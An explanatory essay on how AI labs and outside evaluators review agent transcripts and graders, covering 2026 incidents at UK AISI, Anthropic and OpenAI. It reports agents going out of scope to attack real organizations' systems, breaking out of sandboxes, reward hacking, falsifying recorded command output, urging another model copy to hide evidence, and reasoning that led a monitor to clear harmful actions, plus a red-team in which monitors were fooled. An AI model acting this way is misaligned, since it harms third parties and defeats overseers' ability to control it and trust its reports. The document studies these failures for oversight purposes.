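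If staff had read 20 of the 122 transcripts at random, they would have had about an 85% chance of seeing at least one of the ten affected runs. But most of the out-of-scope actions came from one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and a sample of 20 would have had only a 16% chance of including any particular run. A random sample can therefore give a fair idea of how often agents go out of scope and still miss the worst case. Reading only the transcripts of successful runs could be worse, because an agent that fails its task can still do harm along the way.

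Staff probably found most of the actions. They had only 122 runs to examine, and the agents had left evidence outside the transcripts on GitHub, which hosts the open-source project. Members of the public had also noticed. A maintainer of the project refused the code, and another person opened it in an isolated environment because it looked suspicious. If the agent had attacked only the simulated network, nobody outside UK AISI could have noticed or reported it.

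The counts are less useful for comparing models because the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs, and the other five models took none in 44 runs.

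### A fault in the task as well as the agent

In some of the runs, UK AISI had misconfigured the task instructions, which led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going out of scope. UK AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks push models towards such behavior, but this is only part of the explanation, because some agents also went out of scope with correct instructions.

The July 21 study had described a similar case, in which an agent working on a misconfigured, unsolvable task ran code on an outside service to try to reach UK AISI's evaluation systems and set off a security alert. In both cases, the broken task produced a false failure and also gave the agent a reason to look for a forbidden route. Repeated cheating on one task is therefore a reason to check the task as well as the model. Checking tasks beforehand may prevent some of the cheating that reviewers would otherwise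 have to find.

UK AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and that an agent can solve them by the intended route. It is also introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run. Its instructions had not specifically told agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their internet use, because earlier models had not seemed to need such instructions. CAISI had found a similar gap in its own rules for CVE-Bench.

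### What UK AISI has published since

UK AISI released a technical report with its account of the incident, so outsiders could at least examine the set-up. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) did so at once, and was most surprised that the agents had run without any network restrictions. Given that the developers' filters were also off, he found the attacks on real targets "entirely unsurprising". UK AISI says it already used detailed network controls in all its other evaluations, and admits it was too slow to reconsider the risk of open access as models improved. It has since decided to run future evaluations without internet access, according to Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5*. This should also stop agents from looking up solutions, though it makes the tests less like a real attack.

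In October, UK AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), which tested the model in simulated versions of the original evaluation to find out why it had behaved as it did. The model often reasoned, without a valid basis, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Other developers' models behaved similarly, but to a lesser degree.

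These results add to the July evidence against relying on a model's answers or reasoning. Missing reasoning leaves a reviewer without information, but a false justification can make a harmful action look harmless. For example, an AI reviewer may clear a run because the transcript says "this person is simulated". Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

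Anthropic has analysed the incident separately. It claims its internal systems would have flagged the behavior immediately, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. This means someone outside UK AISI has also read the transcripts, but Anthropic has an interest in how people judge the model.

UK AISI also promised two checks more directly relevant to its own reviewing. It intended to work with METR on an independent review, but the two were still discussing the scope when the incident report came out in August. It was also auditing past evaluations for similar behavior that might have gone unnoticed. By late November 2026, its blog index listed an update on security and the October investigation, but neither METR's review nor the audit results. Either may be under way or published elsewhere.

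The audit could supply some of the evidence that the assurance about published scores lacks. If UK AISI found out-of-scope actions in evaluations whose transcripts staff had already reviewed, it could estimate how often the earlier review had missed them. If it found none, the strength of that result would depend partly on how many transcripts it had searched. After a series of incidents in its own cyber evaluations, Anthropic reported that its AI reviewer had examined 9.2 million transcripts flagged by an initial search for internet access. The reviewer found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Finding known cases is only a modest test of the reviewer, but the published figure helps outsiders judge how extensive the search was.

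## Anthropic: a developer reviewing its own agent evaluations

Unlike METR, CAISI and UK AISI, which mostly test models that other organizations built, Anthropic mostly tests its own. It trains the model, writes or chooses the tasks, runs the grader, and publishes the score alongside a product it sells. As the developer, it can also read the model's reasoning, rerun the model from any step of a transcript, and search the model's training for the cause of a fault. Outsiders usually lack this access; UK AISI, for example, could not see all of the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5.

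### Anthropic's advice on transcripts and graders

*Demystifying evals for AI agents* states Anthropic's rule that its staff do not accept a score until somebody has examined the details of the evaluation and read some transcripts. When a run fails, the reader should work out whether the agent made a real mistake or the grader rejected a valid solution. Anthropic built tools for viewing transcripts and suggests that teams read a sample every week, though it sets no minimum number. It acknowledges that manual review is slow, covers runs unevenly and suffers when reviewers get tired.

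Much of the advice aims to prevent faults before anyone runs an agent. Each task should have a reference solution, a known working answer that passes every grader. In the invoice example, writing one would expose the grader that looks for `report.py`, but only if the writer had just the instructions to work from. The evaluator who wrote the grader would probably name the script `report.py` without thinking about it. Anthropic also says that two experts should independently reach the same verdict on an attempt and be able to pass the task themselves, which is a better test for this problem.

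Anthropic recommends using a separate language-model grader for each criterion, allowing graders to answer "Unknown", and comparing their judgments with those of human experts. It says occasional human review is enough once the system is robust. Dubois and colleagues give stricter advice, which is to validate a scanner again whenever its underlying model changes.

The guide describes several kinds of faults from Anthropic's experience. In some internal evaluations, Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading the version history left behind by earlier runs. These were false passes, like the one in which the invoice agent copied the maintainers' fix. In a test on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that gave the customer a better result than the expected solution, but the grader marked the attempt as a failure.

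The guide also describes a fault that METR found in its own tasks. The instructions for several tasks set a target score, but the grader passed only agents that exceeded it. A model that stopped at the target, as instructed, failed, while one that ignored the target and kept going could pass. Anthropic says the error penalized models like Claude, which gives the company a reason to publicize it, but the fault would be serious whichever model it hurt, because it rewards agents for disregarding instructions.

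### CORE-Bench: from 42% to 95%

The guide's largest correction was to a score on CORE-Bench, a public benchmark in which agents try to reproduce the results of scientific papers using the papers' code and data. Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected correctly rounded numbers, such as the 96.12 mentioned earlier. The researcher also found ambiguous instructions and tasks whose random variation made exact reproduction impossible. After Anthropic fixed the bugs and switched to a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%.

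Because the scaffold changed too, and Anthropic reports only the first and last scores, the 53-point rise doesn't measure the grader's errors. If the grader never passed wrong answers, the observed score is $s(1-b)$, where $s$ is the true success rate and $b$ is the share of correct work that the grader fails. A score of 42% could then mean that Opus 4.5 already succeeded 95% of the time with the old scaffold and the grader failed 56% of its correct work, or that the old scaffold limited it to a true rate of 60% and the grader failed 30%.

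Anthropic could have separated the two effects by running the corrected grader on the answers from the original runs. The agent's answers would be the same, so any rise in the score would be due to the corrected grader. This wouldn't work for the ambiguous instructions, since the agent might have answered differently if they had been clear.

Making a grader more lenient can also create false passes. If the new grader accepts anything within 1% of 96.124991, it passes 96.12, but it also passes an agent that ran the wrong analysis and got 95.5. So someone has to check the newly accepted answers as well as the old rejections. The guide does not report such a check for CORE-Bench.

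A developer has more reason to investigate a disappointing score than a flattering one. If a lenient grader had given Opus 4.5 95% at the start, people would have been less likely to spend as long looking for errors. This produces the same bias as METR's search of failed runs, with an added commercial motive. Outsiders can run the corrected version of a public benchmark such as CORE-Bench on competing models. If the benchmark is private, a developer could make only legitimate repairs and still produce an unfair comparison by updating only its own model's score.

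Anthropic's staff sometimes investigate unexpectedly good results. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes a case in which Buleandra, of Anthropic's Applied AI team, saw a newer model score far above an older one. He was about to report this to the research team as a capability gain, but he read the transcripts first. The newer model tended to limit the number of rows its database queries returned, which happened to avoid a defect in the evaluation software. After he fixed the defect, much of the gain disappeared. Arize, which sells evaluation tools, gives no scores. The case illustrates the value of reading transcripts of successful runs, but it does not show how often Anthropic does so.

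### Six runs out of 141,006

A much larger review began after OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026, that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, reports that staff started searching the company's cybersecurity evaluations on July 23 for runs in which Claude had reached the internet. They found possible cases and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day, and by July 24 they had identified three incidents.

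The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic believed that Claude could have had internet access. In six of them, a model gained unauthorized access to a real organization's systems, and three organizations were affected in total. The earliest cases dated from April. All six runs used environments from Irregular, an outside company that builds cyber evaluations for Anthropic. Claude was told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left the connection open.

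Neither of the two organizations that Anthropic reached had noticed the incidents. Anthropic therefore deserves credit for finding and disclosing incidents that might otherwise have stayed secret. But it had held the evidence for about three months and examined it only after another company's disclosure. US congressman Greg Casar (2026) wrote to Anthropic that nothing in its replies suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. By comparison, UK AISI's network monitoring raised an alarm within three days of the first out-of-scope action.

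Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) gives the main reason. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but for most it only ran automated reviews on a sample of transcripts afterwards. Its checks were weakest for evaluations run with outside partners.

Sampling was very unlikely to find faults this rare. A random sample of 1,000 of the 141,006 transcripts would have had about a 4% chance of including any of the six. An even chance would have required a sample of more than 15,000 transcripts, or 11% of the total. The reviewer would then have had to recognize the problem, which is hard because cyber exercises commonly contain realistic company names and addresses. A reviewer who trusted the instructions could mistake a real server for part of the simulation.

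Anthropic accepts that it and Irregular could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. It also says they could have checked every route to the internet before the evaluations began. That check would have taken far less work. Trying to load an outside website from a test machine takes seconds and might have revealed the open connection before any model used it.

### The fourth incident

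In August, while staff were assembling transcripts to give METR for an independent investigation, they found a set of cyber evaluations with internet access that the July search had missed. The set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic says it had used an agentic search, in which an AI agent looks for the relevant records, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

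The search missed this incident because it left out the transcripts containing it, whereas METR's AI reviewers overlooked hacks in transcripts they had been given. Even a perfect reader would have missed it. The figure of 141,006 counted only the runs that Anthropic had thought to include, so nobody could tell from it that others were missing.

Casar had raised this point in his letter of September 2, complaining that Anthropic had not fully answered which models, dates and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, or whether it could confirm that there were only three incidents. Anthropic disclosed the fourth a week later. Casar had no access to the transcripts, but an outsider does not need access to ask how an organization chose what to search.

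Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. Its AI reviewer, Claude, read only 9.2 million of these, about 2%, so the result depends heavily on how well the initial scan recognized signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. Anthropic's conclusion that it found no other cases "of similar or worse severity" does not rule out less severe ones. Its August post mentions internal evaluations in which models had used gaps in their isolation without compromising any outside system.

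### When a model's reasoning misleads the reviewer

Anthropic also reinterpreted transcripts it had already read. In July it wrote that Claude had attacked real systems because it believed they were part of the exercise, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In September it withdrew this claim, saying it should not have been so confident about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them.

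The correction relied on an experiment that requires access to the model. For the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, researchers restarted the run at chosen points and edited the evidence the model saw. Clearer evidence that the environment was real did not meaningfully change the model's behavior, although it stopped when the evidence was unambiguous. The model's stated belief that it was in a simulation was therefore a poor explanation of its actions. Anthropic attributes its earlier mistaken interpretation, which was more favorable to the company, to its haste to publish.

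Claude's reasoning also misled an AI reviewer. Anthropic tested a monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8, part of the system it uses to check records of internal agent use after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's reasoning led it to classify the activity as permitted. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the commands, their results and the messages to the model, the monitor flagged about 50%.

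In another incident, involving an unreleased research model, the monitor would by contrast have caught the run, but probably only because the model described the harm in its reasoning. METR had found on MALT that hiding the reasoning made little difference to the detection of reward hacking. Anthropic's two cases suggest that the difference could be large in individual runs even when it is small on average. Running the monitor twice, once with the reasoning and once without, would probably have caught both incidents, but with more computing and more false alarms.

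A model's reasoning is useful to reviewers only if training hasn't taught the model to hide it. Anthropic found that it had accidentally trained some models on their private reasoning in a fraction of runs, and has since added technical safeguards against this. METR had warned that penalizing detected hacks poses a similar danger.

### The changes of August 2026

Most of the changes in Anthropic's August post move the checks to an earlier stage. A new classifier monitors evaluations as they run. If a model tries to break out of its environment or unexpectedly reaches the internet, the classifier blocks the command, ends the task and alerts a person. In Anthropic's tests, the classifier reliably caught behavior like that in the incidents. But Anthropic built it after the incidents and with such behavior in mind, so the tests are weaker evidence that it would catch kinds of failure Anthropic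 has not yet seen.

Anthropic also asked every partner that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to verify before each evaluation that the environment is sealed, and to confirm that each challenge is solvable. It asked them to state what is in and out of scope, and to phrase the limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment, which turned out to be false in this case. An instruction still applies if somebody has left the connection open, and a reviewer can compare the agent's actions with it.

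The same post gives rare figures on another large private collection, the tasks Anthropic uses for training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever behavior the grader rewards. False passes can therefore teach the model to cheat, whereas in an evaluation they make the score wrong. By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating these training environments faster than it could vet them. In April it froze changes to them for about a month and rebuilt its review process. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and it reinstated them only after repairs.

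Some faulty environments had stayed in use because human reviewers dismissed flags from automated monitors as false alarms. Anthropic says it is tightening its criteria for dismissing flags. Reviewers at METR and CAISI can make the same mistake, and the two organizations' published counts of confirmed cases leave out any that were wrongly dismissed. An organization could estimate how often this happens by having a second person judge a sample of dismissed flags without knowing the first verdict.

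### From transcripts to system cards

The public learns about Anthropic's evaluations mainly from its system cards, which it publishes with new models to report its tests and their results. In the card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic cited the July incidents when it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on September 22, keeps the estimate at "low".

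The Opus 5.5 card also states that Anthropic sees "no indication that it can develop novel offensive capabilities" in cybersecurity. Anthropic has a commercial reason to find false failures on a coding benchmark such as CORE-Bench, because they make its product look worse. The incentive is reversed on a test of dangerous skills, where false failures make the product look safer and may spare the company from adding safeguards. The reassurance such a statement gives therefore depends on how many failed runs somebody read and whether they looked for broken tasks as thoroughly as Anthropic's researcher did on CORE-Bench.

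Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. Its evidence about the models includes reviews of internal transcripts, monitoring during training, and outside tests, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Both models said more often than any other recent Claude model that they suspected they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Reviewers may judge every test transcript correctly and still learn too little about how the model acts when it doesn't suspect a test. Transcripts of ordinary work inside the company can help, and a developer has far more of them than an outside evaluator does.

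### Access and self-interest

Anthropic published one transcript from the incidents, the one for the Mythos 5 run. It said in July that it could not release more at that time because it had to protect the affected organizations. This is a better reason than commercial secrecy, since the transcripts could show how to break into those organizations' systems, but outsiders still have to rely on Anthropic's interpretation. Casar objected that nobody outside the company could test its assurance that the safeguards on its released products would have prevented the attacks. Anthropic later reported that, in a test it ran itself, the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three original incidents.

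The events of 2026 give little sign that Anthropic hid what it found. It disclosed incidents that the victims had not noticed, and later disclosed a fourth incident and withdrew an interpretation that had favored the company. Few outsiders could have searched 481 million transcripts or rerun the models to test their stated beliefs. The weakness was that Anthropic's reviews depended on outside prompts. OpenAI's disclosure led to the first search, and Anthropic discovered the gap in that search while preparing records for METR. Without those two events, the evidence might have stayed unread for much longer.

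Anthropic's agreement with METR gives the investigators access to employees and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, for an initial eight weeks. Other reviews have had narrower terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on a report that Anthropic had written. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) studied how fast AI is accelerating Anthropic's research, but the company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as necessary to avoid helping others speed up, but accepted that they make METR's work harder to check.

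## OpenAI: outside reviewers given private transcripts

OpenAI has let outside reviewers, mostly METR, read its private transcripts several times since 2025. Reviewers who can read the transcripts don't have to accept OpenAI's interpretation of them. The terms of access have varied a great deal, and they largely determine what each review could add to the work of OpenAI's own staff.

### The 2025 pilot on hidden reasoning

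When METR tested o3, it could see the model's messages and commands but not its private reasoning, which OpenAI treats as confidential. For its June 2025 study, METR therefore wrote a classifier, a language model instructed to read the task, private reasoning and output and estimate the likelihood of reward hacking. OpenAI ran the classifier on 2,752 queries that METR had previously sent to o3, then gave METR the 15 highest-scoring items and 10 others chosen at random from the rest.

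METR's staff read the flagged items and confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about reward hacking. This is good evidence that false alarms are rare at the very top of the ranking, but it doesn't show much about items further down. If OpenAI had flagged the top 200 instead, most of the additional 185 could have been false alarms.

The ten random items provide very little evidence about missed hacks. If 1% of the remaining 2,737 items contained hacking, or about 27, the classifier would have put only 15 of 42 hacks at the top, a recall of 36%. Ten random items would have had less than a 10% chance of including any of those 27, so METR would probably have noticed nothing wrong. METR did not report separately what the ten contained, but even if all ten were clean, the 95% upper bound on the share of hacks among the rest would be 26%, or about 700 items.

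METR could have measured recall more easily, because it already had the visible part of every query. It could have picked 50 queries in which its staff had confirmed a hack from the commands alone, and asked OpenAI for the scores of those queries. The share with high scores would have been an estimate of recall, and OpenAI would not have had to reveal any more reasoning. This would have worked only for hacks that show in the commands, and METR would have needed a much larger random sample to cover those that show only in the reasoning.

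In every item METR examined, the reasoning closely matched what o3 said in its output. But the classifier read both the reasoning and the output, so items that mentioned the hack in both probably got the highest scores. If o3 had planned a hack in its reasoning and concealed it in its output, the item might well have ranked below fifteenth.

METR liked the design because it lets a developer offer some outside assurance while revealing very little, in this case 25 pieces of reasoning. But the outsider has to trust the developer to run the classifier as written and return the right items.

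### Who approves the text

By 2026 METR could read raw reasoning itself. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored AI agents. This access was for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR wanted to know whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

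METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report, which the companies had no right to approve. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response.

These terms gave METR more editorial freedom than its earlier agreements, but the companies kept two protections. A company could leave at any point before it approved the use of its information, and METR would not say that it had left. A developer with an embarrassing result could have withdrawn, and readers would have had no reason to suspect it. Companies could also redact or anonymize non-public information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it judged the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions.

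METR also acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies either, explaining that its work depends on good relationships with them. METR relies on developers for access to unreleased models, though not for payment. Its list of updates reports about $71 million in funding commitments over the six months to August 2026.

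In June, a month after the Frontier Risk Report, METR published its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under stricter terms. OpenAI provided the raw reasoning and told METR about incidents inside the company, but METR had signed a standard confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. According to METR, both sides informally understood the approval as a check for confidential information, and it did not change METR's conclusions, takeaways or tone. METR said OpenAI would still have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

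METR's statement is useful evidence about this one report. But an approval right can also discourage evaluators from drafting a sentence or prevent a report from being published, and a statement about edits to a published text can't rule out either effect.

Redactions can remove the evidence for a report's conclusions without changing the conclusions. In a forum comment on METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5, METR's Lucas Sato listed what had been taken out, including details of a checklist of assurances and some longer extracts from the model's reasoning. He said none of this affected the conclusions, but readers would need those extracts to judge whether METR had understood the reasoning correctly.

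Even with the raw reasoning, Sol's time horizon depended on how METR scored the runs with cheating, but the reasoning was more useful for judging the model's behavior. METR saw Sol cheat, and OpenAI reported incidents that included attempts to instruct another copy of the model to conceal evidence. METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and shared such behavior, which suggested that OpenAI would also catch more dangerous tendencies. As with blatant reward hacks, METR could become more worried if such incidents grew rarer, and it said a traditional pre-release test could not show whether a later model had improved or had learned to evade detection.

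### Three people and 1,300 transcripts

After its agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate the agents' behavior. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days.

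The main evidence was about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, each from one agent run, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged (METR 2026, full report). A small fraction of the relevant activity was missing from the data. The original plan allowed two days on site, but OpenAI invited the team back twice to look at more data and run more experiments because the first datasets had limitations.

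Three people could not have read all of the transcripts. At 250 words a minute, a 10,000-word transcript takes 40 minutes to read, so three people reading eight hours a day for six days would get through 216, or about a sixth of the total. METR called the transcripts "extremely long". According to a footnote to that remark, OpenAI redacted some quantitative detail to protect its intellectual property. If the redacted detail was their length, outsiders can't work out how much of the evidence people could have read.

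The investigators therefore delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR calls "often-unreliable". Readers collected details from the report's footnotes in the comments on its LessWrong forum page, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*. OpenAI supplied computing worth roughly $400,000 at its public prices. The AI reviewer was mostly GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the incident, although a summary published by Redwood (Greenblatt, 2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to it.

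One footnote describes a serious error by an AI reviewer. An agent had submitted a malicious change to a private code repository under a harmless-looking description. The reviewer's account did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive, and the investigators considered the account substantially misleading. They asked a second AI reviewer to review the case, and it suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. The investigators found no specific evidence that either reviewer had played down the deception on purpose.

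Two AI reviewers therefore made the same behavior look better than it was. Combining several models, as CAISI did, helps little when they share a bias. A model from another developer might have provided a more independent second review.

Greenblatt later wrote that the AI reviewers' outputs were "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). People caught the misleading account by following up one case, which isn't enough to estimate an error rate. They could have estimated one by choosing 50 of the AI reviewers' accounts at random and reading the transcripts behind them. At 40 minutes each, this would take one person about four working days, though much longer for transcripts of the length METR describes.

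In more than 96 of the transcripts, over 7%, agents had deliberately falsified the recorded output of a command. Greenblatt says the falsifications the team saw were easy to notice because the agents were only testing the technique. The 7% is a lower bound, since the count would have missed a convincing falsification. The investigators did not see an agent succeed in editing the original records. METR argued in October that developers should protect the tools that record agents' behavior as carefully as other security-critical systems.

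The investigators also concluded that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, as opposed to an automatic scorer. That conclusion is less certain than the counts. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion from Claude's stated beliefs, then withdrew it after rerunning the model with altered evidence. METR and Redwood could not run that test on the main model in the incident because OpenAI had deactivated it and said that its own researchers could not use it either. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants outside investigators to be able to run the models involved and analyze their training data.

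OpenAI also limited the investigation to seven questions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it was also limited to the events of July 7–13. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the breach and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation. Greenblatt notes that, by OpenAI's account, related behavior had begun in training in May and the compromise of OpenAI's own systems continued after July 13. The team could not examine either. Anthropic's fourth incident was in transcripts that its first search had not covered, so the choice of dates could easily affect what a review finds.

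Within those limits the review was substantial, running to 91 pages against 37 for OpenAI's own account. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that the outside work informed the company's analysis. Wijk and colleagues state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. But they did not see OpenAI's report before it came out, and checking its claims was not part of their job.

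### Testing the monitor directly

In early 2026 a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents, by playing a misbehaving model and trying to get past it. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's progress report. A real model would have found this much harder, because the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they could also have read the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

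In October METR reported on a similar three-week exercise at OpenAI, in which one METR employee and one Redwood employee found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring.

In these exercises, the tester knows what the monitor should have caught, so misses are obvious. Misses are harder to find by rereading transcripts. In the 2025 pilot, for example, a hack that the classifier missed would most likely have stayed among the 2,727 items that METR never received. The exercises are limited because people choose the tricks, and a model may use others.

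### Embedded evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to admit embedded evaluators, outside experts who work within the company for an extended period. He said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman endorsed the idea and promised "employee-like access", and OpenAI soon said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI also wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

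Two unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight* said that OpenAI and Anthropic were still seeking strict editorial control as late as October 5. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports.

Ten days later Anthropic announced that six METR employees had offices, company computers and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that the METR employees may not see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to those publicly without revealing the withheld text. These terms are clearly better than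 those of the Sol evaluation, although Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, needs approval to publish.

Secrecy also means that few METR colleagues could notice if the six reviewers embedded at Anthropic misread a transcript. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the embedded team's work.

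Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator, Accenture, raised a different problem. Anthropic will pay Accenture for the work and already runs a joint business group with it, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

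OpenAI announced its own program on November 16, with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. METR is to examine misaligned behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, including failures that the company's tests and monitors may have missed. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let METR set its own priorities within that run and sample the run's transcripts and monitoring records. The arrangement is much closer to an audit of OpenAI's reviewing than the 2025 pilot was, because METR can search for failures that OpenAI missed. But OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR had proposed.

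Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models covertly work against their developers. It will publish two reports. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) treats the right to explain such limits as an essential part of the agreement. METR gave up that right in the Frontier Risk Report when it let companies leave silently.

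Mowshowitz welcomed the program but concluded that it falls short of Altman's promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. OpenAI approves in advance which employees Apollo can talk to, though assessors can ask to speak to others. Von Arx argued that employees help reviewers find their blind spots. OpenAI answered that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

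Employees also have to feel free to talk to outside reviewers. In October OpenAI dismissed three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this.

### What a public error report would still add

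The Hugging Face investigation also found a fault in ExploitGym, a public benchmark of hacking tasks with published code that OpenAI's agents had been working on. According to a reader on LessWrong, the investigators estimated that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. An agent that attempts one of these tasks honestly will fail regardless of its ability.

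Because the code is public, other people could test that estimate and debate its meaning. In the same discussion, one reader wrote that the agents had made up the idea that a further check would reject answers they had obtained by cheating. Another replied that the published code contains such a check, so the agents could reasonably have expected it, even though OpenAI apparently used a version without it. The first reader accepted the correction, which required neither the transcripts nor OpenAI's permission. No agreement limited the readers to seven questions or one week in July.

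Outsiders can't check the grading of OpenAI's private tasks, and the program that embeds four firms at OpenAI only partly makes up for this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Transluce will look for omissions in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, while Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers debug training runs. None of the four firms is specifically assigned to check the grades behind OpenAI's published capability scores. If a grader rejects a correct repair on a private coding task, the firms are likely to find the mistake only if it appears in records they are reading for another purpose.

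## SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath: errors found after publication

Outsiders can't count the grading errors left in a private task set after its owner has checked it. They can get a rough idea from benchmarks whose makers checked them before release but whose errors were found later, such as SWE-bench, Terminal-Bench and FrontierMath, whose mathematics problems are almost all private.

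### What three readers per task let through

Each SWE-bench task comes from a reported bug that the maintainers of one of 12 Python projects fixed. The agent gets the bug report and the code from before the fix. The grader runs two groups of tests that the agent hasn't seen. One group fails on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed, and the other checks that nothing else has broken. The maintainers wrote these tests to check their own fix, so the tests sometimes reject other correct fixes. In an example from OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), somebody reported that a function ignored one of its settings. To pass, an agent had to add a warning with the exact wording the maintainers had agreed on in a discussion it could not see.

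To remove faulty tasks from SWE-bench, OpenAI and the benchmark's creators recruited 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of its tasks. Three developers read each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault, which removed 68.3% of the tasks. OpenAI chose 500 of the rest and released them in August 2024 as SWE-bench Verified, along with all the developers' labels. GPT-4o's best score was 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new set.

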